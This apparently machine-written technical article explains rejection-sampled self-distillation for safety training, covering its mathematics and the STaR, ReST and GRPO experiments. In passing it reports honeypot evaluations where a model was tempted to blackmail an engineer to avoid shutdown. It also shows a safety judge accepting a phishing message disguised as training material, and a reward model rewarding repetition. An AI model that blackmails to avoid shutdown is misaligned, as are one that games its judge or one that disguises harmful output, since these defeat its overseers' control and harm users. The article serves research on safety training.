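# Limits of rejection-sampled self-distillation as a safety training method

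## The method and its use in safety training

Rejection-sampled self-distillation trains a language model on a selection of its own answers. Developers sample several answers from the model for each of many prompts, have a judge accept or reject each answer, and then train the same model on the accepted ones. When the judge selects for safety, developers hope the model will comply with dangerous requests less often. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, traces the term "rejection sampling" to computational statistics. Statisticians use the method when they cannot sample a distribution directly. They draw from an easier distribution and discard the draws that fail a check. In self-distillation, the easier distribution is the model before this training.

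Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer $y$ is complete. The product of the chosen tokens' probabilities is $p(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model gives answer $y$. The model therefore has a distribution over answers to each request, and a model that refuses a dangerous request on one draw may comply on the next.

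Supervised fine-tuning changes that distribution using pairs of prompts $x and answers $y$ supplied by developers. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over the pairs, which raises the probability of the supplied answers. Since the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, the combined probability of the other answers must fall.

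### The algorithm

Published versions differ in their details, but nearly all of them follow these steps:

1. Choose the prompts. For safety training these are mostly harmful requests or tempting situations, usually mixed with harmless requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.
2. Draw $N$ sample answers to each prompt from the starting model, meaning the model as it stands before this training.
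3. Have the judge assess every sample.
4. Keep some of the samples and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the model on the kept prompt–answer pairs.
6. Stop, or go back to step 2 with the newly trained model producing the samples.

A round is one pass of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a typical repeated version, in which each round samples 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and trains the current model further on the best answer to each prompt. Other versions restart the training each round. In *STAR-S* (2026), a safety method, the latest model generates the next round's data, but fine-tuning always starts from the original base model.

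### One request through the loop

Suppose the prompt asks for a text message that pretends to come from a bank and gets the reader to hand over a password. The developers draw four samples, and the judge gives each a safety score between 0 and 1, accepting anything above 0.5. (The answers and scores are made up for illustration.)

| Sample | Answer, shortened | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
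| A | "Your account is locked. Confirm your password here: …" | 0.05 | Reject |
| B | "Phishing is illegal, so be careful. The message could say: …" | 0.10 | Reject |
| C | "I won't write that, but I can show you how to spot such messages." | 0.95 | Accept |
| D | "For a staff training course, you might use this example: …" | 0.70 | Accept |

The judge is right about A, B and C but wrong about D. D contains the same usable message as A and makes it look respectable by presenting it as material for a training course, which the user never mentioned.

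What happens next depends on the rule for keeping samples. If the developers keep everything that the judge accepts, C and D both become training examples, and fine-tuning makes both more likely. If they keep only the best of the $N$ samples, C goes in and D drops out. Best-of-$N$ selection needs a judge that gives scores, and without a minimum score it has an awkward property: every prompt yields a training example, even one where all four answers were bad. Under the accept-all rule such a prompt contributes nothing. Lambert also describes ranking all the answers to all the prompts in one list and keeping the top ones. In his worked example with five prompts, one prompt supplies two of the five kept answers and another supplies none. (Best-of-$N$ is also the name of a technique for answering users, in which software returns the highest-scoring of several answers and the model itself never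 changes.)

Rejection sampling leaves samples A and B out of the training data rather than marking them as bad. They become less likely only to the extent that the kept answers gain probability.

The acceptance rate is the probability that the judge accepts a sample from the model on this prompt. The judge accepted two of the four samples, so a rough estimate of the rate is one half. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, write the rate as the sum of $p(y \mid x)$ over all the answers $y$ that the judge would accept. It depends on the model, the prompt and the judge, so a stricter judge lowers it even if the model stays the same.

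### Kinds of judge

In mathematics the judge can be an answer checker, a program that compares the model's final answer with a known solution. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early version of the loop, used one. Safety questions rarely have a known solution to check against, so developers use other models as judges. One option is a safety classifier, a model trained to label answers as safe or unsafe. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters. Reward models, typically trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, give a score instead of a label. The judge can also be a general-purpose language model prompted with what to look for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge of this sort at OpenAI, a reasoning model given the company's written safety policy.

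The filter's criterion matters as much as its type. A classifier that checks only for harmful content will accept a refusal of a harmless request, such as one for help baking bread. The judge in *STAR-S* therefore keeps refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

An experiment outside safety suggests how much the judge's filtering matters. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports fine-tuning GLM-4.6, a large open model, on records of long coding and tool-use tasks. The model averaged 0.405 on five benchmarks before this training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered records, and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. The paper treats this as proof that filtering drives improvement, but the gain over the original model is only 0.016, so the filter mostly prevented damage.

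### Distillation and reinforcement learning

In ordinary distillation the training answers come from a different model, the teacher, which is usually larger. NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) names several such teachers, including a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model that supplied software engineering examples. The same answers can be used for both self-distillation and ordinary distillation. According to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Meta collected best-of-$N$ samples for its Llama 2-Chat models only from the largest one, with 70 billion parameters, and also fine-tuned the smaller ones on them, which was ordinary distillation for the smaller models.

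One reason to care about the source of the answers is that it affects how far training pulls the model from where it began. The usual measure is KL divergence. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over answers to the same prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as $q$ favours answers that $p$ makes rare. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If $p$ refuses half the time and complies half the time, and $q$ refuses nine times in ten, the divergence of $q$ from $p$ is about 0.37 nats. Lee and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions made up only of accepted answers, the closest to the starting model by this measure is the model's own accepted answers in their original proportions. A teacher's accepted answers lie further away unless they happen to come in the same proportions, and this holds even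 for a teacher of the same size. The result concerns the target of training. It leaves open how well a fine-tuned model hits the target, and whether closeness to the old model is worth having when the old model behaves badly.

Rejection-sampled self-distillation more closely resembles reinforcement learning, in which a model also produces samples that are then scored. Reinforcement learning, however, keeps drawing new samples as the model changes. In rejection-sampled self-distillation, the samples are on-policy, meaning they come from the model in its current state, only at the start of a round. After the first parameter update, the model is learning from answers given by a slightly older version of itself.

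Most reinforcement learning also makes more use of failures. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each sample against the others for the same prompt, so in the phishing example it would lower the probability of A and B as well as raise that of C. The filter uses only the accepted samples. Zelikman and colleagues show that a basic reinforcement learning objective reduces to this when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the terms for wrong answers are multiplied by zero. On that view, the method is a crude form of reinforcement learning that takes many training steps on one batch of samples.

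### Use by developers

Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its field. Much of what companies have documented concerns reasoning ability. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning, then collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from it for further fine-tuning, keeping only correct ones. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a developer's report on a model for agents in the physical world, describes a similar step in which the developer sampled four attempts per question, kept about a million examples, and restarted training from the pre-training checkpoint.

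The plainest documented use of the method for safety comes from Anthropic. Its researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in honeypot evaluations, which tempt a model to do wrong, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that they sampled the model on each prompt and kept the cases in which it did not misbehave. The longer account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, reports about 10,000 transcripts and 30 million tokens, with a prompted language model as judge. This plain version had only a minor effect, and the researchers moved on to variants. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on prompts of this kind, but Kutasov and colleagues also used such prompts in reinforcement learning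 and do not specify which method was used for those two models.

Other developers use the same filter as one step in a longer recipe. Reflection, a company that makes open-weight models (models that anyone can download), describes its recipe in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model receives the company's safety policy together with a request and produces several candidate answers with reasoning. A language-model judge discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. A separate model then rewrites the reasoning in the remaining answers, and Reflection removes the policy from the prompt before fine-tuning. Reflection does not name the model it sampled, so this may be distillation from a different model rather than self-distillation. OpenAI's recipe for GPT-5, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, also adds the policy during sampling, removes it for training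 and filters out unsafe answers with a judge. Both companies then apply reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell from the finished model what the filtered fine-tuning contributed.

The method is appealing partly because it saves labor and computing time. Nobody has to write example answers by hand, and the training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, which developers can read beforehand. Reinforcement learning is more delicate because the training data change as the model changes. On the smallest model they tested, Lee and colleagues needed about one-seventh of GRPO's running time, including time to generate answers, and got better safety scores with comparable reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for most of their experiments because they could try many versions of a dataset quickly.

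The other advantage is that the answers are already in the model's own style, which may help preserve its other abilities. Lee and colleagues compared their method with SafeChain, which trains on a teacher's answers to the same prompts. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 64.9% on four reasoning benchmarks before training, 60.9% after SafeChain, and 64.4% after training on its own filtered answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-distillation, because their method also instructs the model to refuse when sampling answers to harmful prompts, but the smaller drop is consistent with the argument about KL divergence.

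### Three suspected limits

The method can only select from what the model already produces, and that is the source of the most basic doubt. Perhaps it makes existing behaviour more frequent and adds nothing new. Suppose that, before training, a very large number of samples on some prompt contains no acceptable answer. **Does the trained model ever give one?**

A second suspicion is that the model's range shrinks. Some loss of variety is the purpose of the exercise, since the bad answers are supposed to go, so a bare count of distinct answers before and after proves little. **Does the trained model also lose acceptable answers, or stop expressing doubt where doubt is warranted, to a degree that removing the bad answers cannot explain?**

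The last concerns sample D. The judge accepted it, so the model trains on it as an example of good conduct. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, warn that systematic biases may grow when one model both generates the answers and judges them, but a separate judge can have gaps of its own. **Do bad answers that the judge accepts become more common after training, and does their share keep rising from round to round?**

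## What filtering does to a model's output distribution

In a simplified version of the earlier fake bank message example, the starting model has only four possible answers to the request, listed in the table. It gives A with probability 0.4, B with 0.1, C with 0.3 and D with 0.2. The judge accepts C and D, so the acceptance rate is 0.5. With unlimited samples, 60% of the accepted answers would be C and 40% would be D, and fine-tuning on them pushes the model towards those proportions.

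The general rule is short. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the starting model's distribution and $A(x)$ its acceptance rate on prompt $x$, and assume that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. The accepted distribution is

$$p^{+}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p(y \mid x)/A(x) & \text{if the judge accepts } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $A(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one again. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this distribution the filtered model.

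Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the model $p_\theta$ to reduce a loss, the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. With unlimited samples, this loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p^{+} \,\|\, p_\theta)$ plus a constant that training cannot change. It is therefore lowest when $p_\theta$ equals $p^{+}$, which makes $p^{+}$ the target of training. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning in these terms.

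### How far the target lies from the starting model

The result of Lee and colleagues, that no other accepted-only distribution is closer to the starting model, takes one line to prove. Let $r$ be any distribution that contains only accepted answers. On those answers $p = A(x)\,p^{+}$, and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y \mid x) \log \frac{r(y \mid x)}{A(x)\,p^{+}(y \mid x)} = -\log A(x) + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}).$$

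The first term is the same for every $r$. The second is never negative and is zero only when $r = p^{+}$. The accepted distribution $p^{+}$ is therefore the unique candidate closest to $p$, with a divergence of $-\log A(x)$. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) compares the equation to Pythagoras's theorem, since the divergence between $p$ and any other candidate is the sum of the divergence between $p$ and $p^{+}$ and the divergence between $p^{+}$ and that candidate.

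Total variation distance, another measure of the change, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. Between $p^{+}$ and $p$ it is exactly $1 - A(x)$, because filtering moves that much probability from rejected answers to accepted ones.

| Acceptance rate | KL cost (nats) | Total variation distance | Factor by which each accepted answer gains |
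|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 100 |

The top row is typical of harmless requests, where a safety judge accepts nearly everything, so the target is almost the same as the starting model. Lee and colleagues point out that any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, can change by at most $1 - A(x)$ between the two. The bottom row describes a dangerous request that the model almost always complies with. Here the target is very different from the starting model, but developers need 100 samples on average to find one acceptable answer, and a batch of four contains one only about 4% of the time.

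### Selection without improvement

For any two accepted answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the factor $A(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{p^{+}(y_1 \mid x)}{p^{+}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

Filtering doubles the probability of both C and D, so C remains one and a half times as likely as D. A yes/no verdict doesn't show which acceptable answer is better, so filtering keeps acceptable answers in the same proportions. If the starting model writes ten curt refusals for every helpful one, and the judge accepts both kinds, the target has the same ten-to-one mix.

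The factor $1/A(x)$ also limits what filtering can do for rare answers. Suppose the ideal reply to the phishing request has a probability of one in a billion. At an acceptance rate of one half, its probability in the target is two in a billion. Filtering makes a very rare answer common only if the judge rejects almost everything else, even though language models generally give every possible text some probability.

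### Where the training signal comes from

What happens if the developers skip the judge and train on every sample? On average, nothing. The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make $y$ more likely. Averaged over the model's own samples, it is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

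Each sample pushes up its own probability, and across all possible samples the pushes cancel. With the filter in place they no longer do. Let $A_\theta(x)$ be the acceptance rate as a function of the parameters. At the start of a round, when $p_\theta$ still equals $p$, the average over accepted samples is

$$\sum_y p^{+}(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{A(x)} \sum_{y \text{ accepted}} \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta A_\theta(x)}{A(x)}.$$

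If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward is $A_\theta(x)$, and its gradient is the policy gradient. So the first update of filtered fine-tuning has the same direction as an update from the simplest form of reinforcement learning and differs only in size. Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves this identity for a general class of decision problems. The identity is a more precise version of the connection that Zelikman and colleagues drew for STaR, and it means that the expected learning signal comes entirely from the judge's verdicts.

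The two methods diverge after the first update. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that further steps on the same samples move the model towards the fixed target those samples define, instead of following the current model's policy gradient. This can speed up training. The paper studies a simplified setting with $K$ possible answers, all of which earn some reward, where the best answer starts with a small probability $x$. Drawing new samples after every step leaves the model stuck around mediocre answers for at least the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps. Keeping each batch for about $1/x$ steps cuts the total to the order of $(1/x)\log(1/x)$. With three answers and $x = 0.01$, that is roughly 10,000 steps against 460, ignoring constants.

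### When the model cannot match the target

In practice, training does not reach a perfect fit. Let $\delta = \mathrm{KL}(p^{+} \,\|\, p_\theta)$ be the divergence that remains on a prompt after training. Lee and colleagues prove that the judge would reject at most a fraction $1 - e^{-\delta}$ of the trained model's answers. For $\delta = 0.05$ nats, this bound is 4.9%.

A small example by Dymetman shows how poor the fit can be. The answers are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the judge accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The starting model's acceptance rate is about 0.35. The model in training conditions each token only on the previous one, so it cannot copy the first token into the last place. Its best fit to the accepted distribution still has a divergence of 1.02 nats and an acceptance rate of only 0.39. At that divergence, the bound allows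 a rejection rate of up to 64%, close to the actual 61%.

In the same example, reinforcement learning with a weak penalty for leaving the starting model raises the acceptance rate to nearly 1, but the model gives a single sequence, three zeros, 99.6% of the time. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) traces such differences to the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^{+} \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which is large when the model gives too little probability to an accepted answer. Reinforcement learning minimises a divergence that approaches $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^{+})$ as the penalty shrinks, and this is large when the model gives rejected answers. A model that cannot both cover the accepted answers and avoid the rejected ones will tend to keep some rejected answers under the first objective and lose some accepted ones under the second.

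Language models see all of the preceding text, so this obstacle does not apply to them. However, Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple judges, no model that writes one token at a time can match the accepted distribution exactly. It is unknown how often this matters for safety judges.

### Repeated rounds

Suppose instead that the fit is perfect and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. After one round, the model gives only answers the judge accepts. A second round on the same prompts then leaves the model unchanged, because the acceptance rate $A(x)$ is 1 and the KL divergence between the filtered and unfiltered distributions, $-\log A(x)$, is zero. If a second round does help, then the first fit was imperfect, the prompts were new or the judge was different.

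*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case where the imperfect fit is the reason. The model reasons in steps and sees only the previous step. The smallest version has two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps cancel out to give the right final answer. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.6. An answer checker then accepts 52% of the chains, made up of the 36% with two right steps and the 16% with two wrong ones. Because the model chooses the second step without seeing the question, it cannot learn to make its errors in cancelling pairs. Training on the accepted chains only raises the probability that each step is right to 69%, the share of right steps in those chains. The acceptance rate rises to 57% after one round, 72% after two and 93% after three, whereas a perfect fit to whole chains would have reached 100% after one round.

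Some judges are not consistent. A prompted language model may accept an answer on one run and reject it on the next. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the judge accepts $y$. One round of perfect fitting gives each answer a weight of $p(y)\,a(y)$, and $t$ rounds give

$$p_t(y) \propto p(y)\,a(y)^t,$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the weights still have to be rescaled to sum to one. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, derive this as a special case of a more general formula. Applied to the phishing request, with the judge's scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.70 as acceptance probabilities, it gives the following shares.

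| Answer | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Fixed cut-off at 0.5, any number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| C | 30% | 63% | 87% | 97% | 60% |
| D | 20% | 31% | 13% | 3% | 40% |

The share of outputs that are D, the disguised phishing message, rises at first and then falls. An answer's share rises in a round when its acceptance probability is above the model's current average acceptance probability. That average starts at 0.46, below D's 0.70, but is 0.81 after one round. Under the fixed cut-off, D's share stays at 40% permanently.

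Brun and Sun prove that repeating the process leads to the answer with the highest acceptance probability among those the starting model can give. That may be a bad answer if the judge favours one. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues had already proved a similar result for an equivalent algorithm in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021). Both proofs assume exact fitting.

The approach can be slow. In one of Russo's examples, the model picks each of two options half the time, and the judge accepts them with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. One round raises the acceptance rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing the better option. By the formula above, closing half of the gap takes about 55 rounds. Russo shows that the relative gain from a round equals the variance of the acceptance probabilities divided by the square of their mean. Exact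 filtering therefore never lowers the acceptance rate, but it barely raises it when the judge accepts all of the model's answers with nearly the same probability.

### Best-of-N selection

Keeping only the highest-scoring of $N$ samples leads to a different target. Its KL divergence from the starting model is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which for $N = 10$ is 1.40 nats. The accept-all rule moves the target that far when the acceptance rate is about one in four. Researchers have often treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. It is close to the truth when every single answer is so improbable that the same one rarely turns up twice. In their counterexample there are two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, and the divergence never exceeds 0.69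 nats, however large $N$ becomes.

Best-of-$N$ selection multiplies an answer's probability by at most $N$, because it can select only from the $N$ samples the model produces. It therefore changes the distribution little on prompts where acceptable answers are rare, which are the prompts that worry safety developers. With a yes/no judge and an acceptance rate of 0.01, at least one of ten samples is acceptable 9.6% of the time. More than 90% of the answers in the best-of-10 target are therefore still unacceptable, and the target is 0.13 nats from the starting model. The accept-all target for the same prompt contains only acceptable answers and is 4.6 nats away.

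### Sharpening: the model's own score as the judge

So far, the judge has used information from outside the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study what training can achieve without such information. In the case they analyse most closely, an answer's score is $\log p(y \mid x)$, the log-probability the model assigns to it. The developers draw $N$ samples, keep the one with the highest score, and fine-tune the model on it. Huang and colleagues call the result sharpening, because it concentrates probability on the answers that were already the most likely.

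Huang and colleagues acknowledge that training on filtered samples gives the model no new information. The gain is computational. Finding the most likely answer to a prompt can be extremely hard, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy, so sampling and scoring can find high-scoring answers that the model seldom produces. Training on those answers then removes the need to repeat the search. The method works only if the starting model gives the high-scoring answers enough probability for them to appear among the samples. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on six tasks with seven models, taking the best of 50 samples, and it often beat the usual shortcut of picking the most likely token at each step.

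That success depends on likely answers also being good ones, which is plausible in mathematics but much less so for dangerous requests. A reinforcement learning version of sharpening has a target proportional to $p(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ sharpens more. At $\beta = 1$ this squares the probabilities, which makes a model that usually complies comply more often. In the phishing example, squaring raises outright compliance (answer A), the most likely answer, from 40% to 53%, while the good refusal (answer C) stays at 30%. Huang and colleagues also count prompting the model to judge its own answers as a kind of self-scoring. This may work better for safety if the model can recognise harm in answers that it would still give.

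### Finite data and a shared network

All of these targets assume unlimited samples, and Russo likewise sets aside most effects of finite data and of the network's limited ability to fit it. In practice, a prompt may supply only one or two accepted answers. If C is the only one, the loss on that prompt is lowest for a model that reproduces C word for word every time, even though the accepted distribution would also include D and, in a realistic case, thousands of other texts. Unfiltered training also stops being neutral, because a small batch over-represents some answers by chance. Repeated passes over the same data (epochs) make this worse, because each pass pulls the model closer to the particular texts in the batch. Lee and colleagues made three passes over their data.

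The equations also treat each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes the model more likely to refuse phishing requests can also change its answers to requests for malware or bread recipes. Developers rely on some of this spillover because users will send prompts that were not in the training set. Because of spillover, the $1/A(x)$ limit on how much an answer's probability can grow applies only to the target for one prompt in isolation. Training on other prompts can raise the probability well beyond that limit, or lower the probability of an answer that the judge would have accepted.

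## What the STaR, ReST and rejection-sampling experiments found

In all the original experiments, researchers trained a model on its own accepted answers to one set of problems, then tested it on different problems of the same kind, so any measured gains had to carry over to new problems. Nearly all of this work concerns mathematics, code and translation rather than safety.

### STaR and the answer as a hint

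Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The tasks were adding two numbers, CommonsenseQA (five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and GSM8K (school math word problems). A few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out its reasoning before answering. The model answered each question once by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next token. They checked only the final answer, not the reasoning. In each round, they started again from the original GPT-J and trained it on the latest model's correct answers.

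A question that the model gets wrong supplies no training example, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. To get past this, STaR gave the model the correct answer to each missed question as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the reasoning ended in the right answer, STaR deleted the hint and trained on the result as if the model had found it unaided.

On addition the hints made a large difference. GPT-J started with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, reached 32% after one round with hints, and after 16 rounds got 89.5% right across sums of one to five digits. Without hints it learned the lengths roughly in order, staying poor at one length until it was good at the length below. The other tasks gave smaller effects:

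| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give the final answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The best CommonsenseQA result nearly matches the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Accuracy on GSM8K took 36 rounds to triple, and the model still got about nine in ten problems wrong. Hints barely helped on GSM8K, adding examples for only 0.5% of the training problems.

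The loop also needs some correct answers to start from. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the first round works only if the model already does better than chance.

### ReST and a learned judge

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) replaced the answer checker with a learned reward model, Metric X, which scored each new translation without using a human reference. The task was translation in three language pairs, and the starting models had already been trained on human translations. ReST samples many translations, fine-tunes on those above a score threshold, then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the smaller set that remains. It makes several such passes before drawing new samples for the next round. The human translations stay in the training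 pool throughout, so the method is not pure self-distillation.

On German-to-English translation, the starting model averaged 70.9 out of 100 on the reward model's scale. Training on all the samples without a filter gave 71.9. This small gain fits the earlier argument that unfiltered samples carry no signal on average. One round of ReST with four rising thresholds gave 77.8, and two rounds gave 83.1. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 71.6 with about as much data as one round of ReST. PPO also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while ReST lost none.

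Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the starting model, but their ranking of the versions did not match the ranking by reward-model score. They rated the version with a single round highest, even though the reward kept rising with further rounds. Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model became less accurate as the translations moved away from those of the original model. They had also noticed that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score.

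### Distinct solutions matter more than many solutions

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba (2023) studied a single round of rejection sampling on GSM8K in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions, then sampled 100 solutions per training question from each model. They rejected solutions with wrong final answers and used a Python program to reject those with wrong intermediate calculations. For each question, they kept one accepted solution per distinct list of equations, counting the same equations in a different order as a distinct list. They added these to the human-written solutions and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the mixture.

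| Model | Test accuracy, human solutions only | Test accuracy, own solutions added | Correct solutions per 100 samples | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

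The largest model, at 33B parameters, produced the most correct solutions but gained nothing from them. Yuan and colleagues think it had memorised the human solutions so well that it mostly repeated them. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes unlikely tokens more common, increased the number of distinct solutions to 4.77 per question, but the researchers did not pursue this because sampling from the model was so slow.

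Two further results support their view that distinct solutions are what count. Keeping duplicates gave about the same accuracy as removing them, and slightly lower accuracy for three of the four models tested. Pooling the solutions of the four smaller models gave 12.84 distinct solutions per question and raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 49.3%. The 33B model finally improved, to 57.9%, when trained on a pool that also included its own solutions. Its own samples had added only 0.81 distinct solutions per question to that pool, so the gain came almost entirely from other models' solutions. For the 33B model, this was closer to ordinary distillation, with teachers weaker than the student.

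### ReST-EM and what later rounds add

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested a simplified ReST on much larger models, Google's PaLM 2 family. They called it ReST-EM, after expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps in a similar way. They used 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, judging solutions by their final answer, and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS, judging solutions by running test cases. In each round, they sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem and kept at most ten correct ones for each, so that easy problems would not fill the training set. They restarted fine-tuning from the base model every round.

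Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. A third round of training raised the largest model's MATH accuracy from 41% to 41.9%. On APPS, however, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval, another programming test. Accuracy on the training problems still rose steadily, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, made worse by the smaller number of APPS problems.

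One experiment tested whether later rounds help only by supplying more data. A single round on MATH with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%, below the result after two ordinary rounds. New samples from an improved model therefore seem to help more than extra samples from the old one, although the differences are small and come from single training runs.

Three other comparisons bear on the choices described earlier:

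- **Own solutions against human ones.** On the same 5,000 or so questions, with one solution each, the model learned more from its own solutions than from human-written ones. This supports the idea that answers in the model's own style are easier to learn from.
- **Own solutions against a larger model's.** A small PaLM 2 model learned more from the largest model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions. Being close to the starting model is evidently not the only thing that makes data useful.
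- **Restarting against continuing.** Restarting from the base model each round matched continued training on APPS and did substantially better on HumanEval.

Singh and colleagues gave up STaR's hints after early trials, because they produced many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning.

### A controlled comparison with GRPO

None of these experiments included GRPO, which appeared in 2024. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared it with filtered fine-tuning, using the same prompts and checker, to test whether GRPO's advantage comes from how it learns or just from the data it ends up using. GRPO gets no signal from a prompt when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so in effect it selects prompts of middling difficulty. Filtered fine-tuning might do as well on prompts selected that way.

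The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without chat training. Each problem applied a series of operations to a range of integers. One hard problem was to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, then keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median, which is 652. A program computed the exact answer to every problem.

Chaudhry used three sets of training prompts. The easy set had 100 prompts that the base model usually solved, and the mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard ones. The curated set contained the 73 mixed prompts that the base model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. For filtered fine-tuning, the base model answered each prompt 192 times and was then trained on all the distinct correct answers. GRPO used 19,200 samples over 300 steps, the same number as filtered fine-tuning on either the easy or the mixed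 set. Chaudhry also ran three rounds of filtered fine-tuning on the curated prompts, with new samples each round.

The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds, except for the base model and the two control rewards, which have one run each. Sampled accuracy is the average over eight random attempts per problem. The last column covers 100 of the 300 test problems.

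| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Filtered, one round, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| Filtered, one round, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
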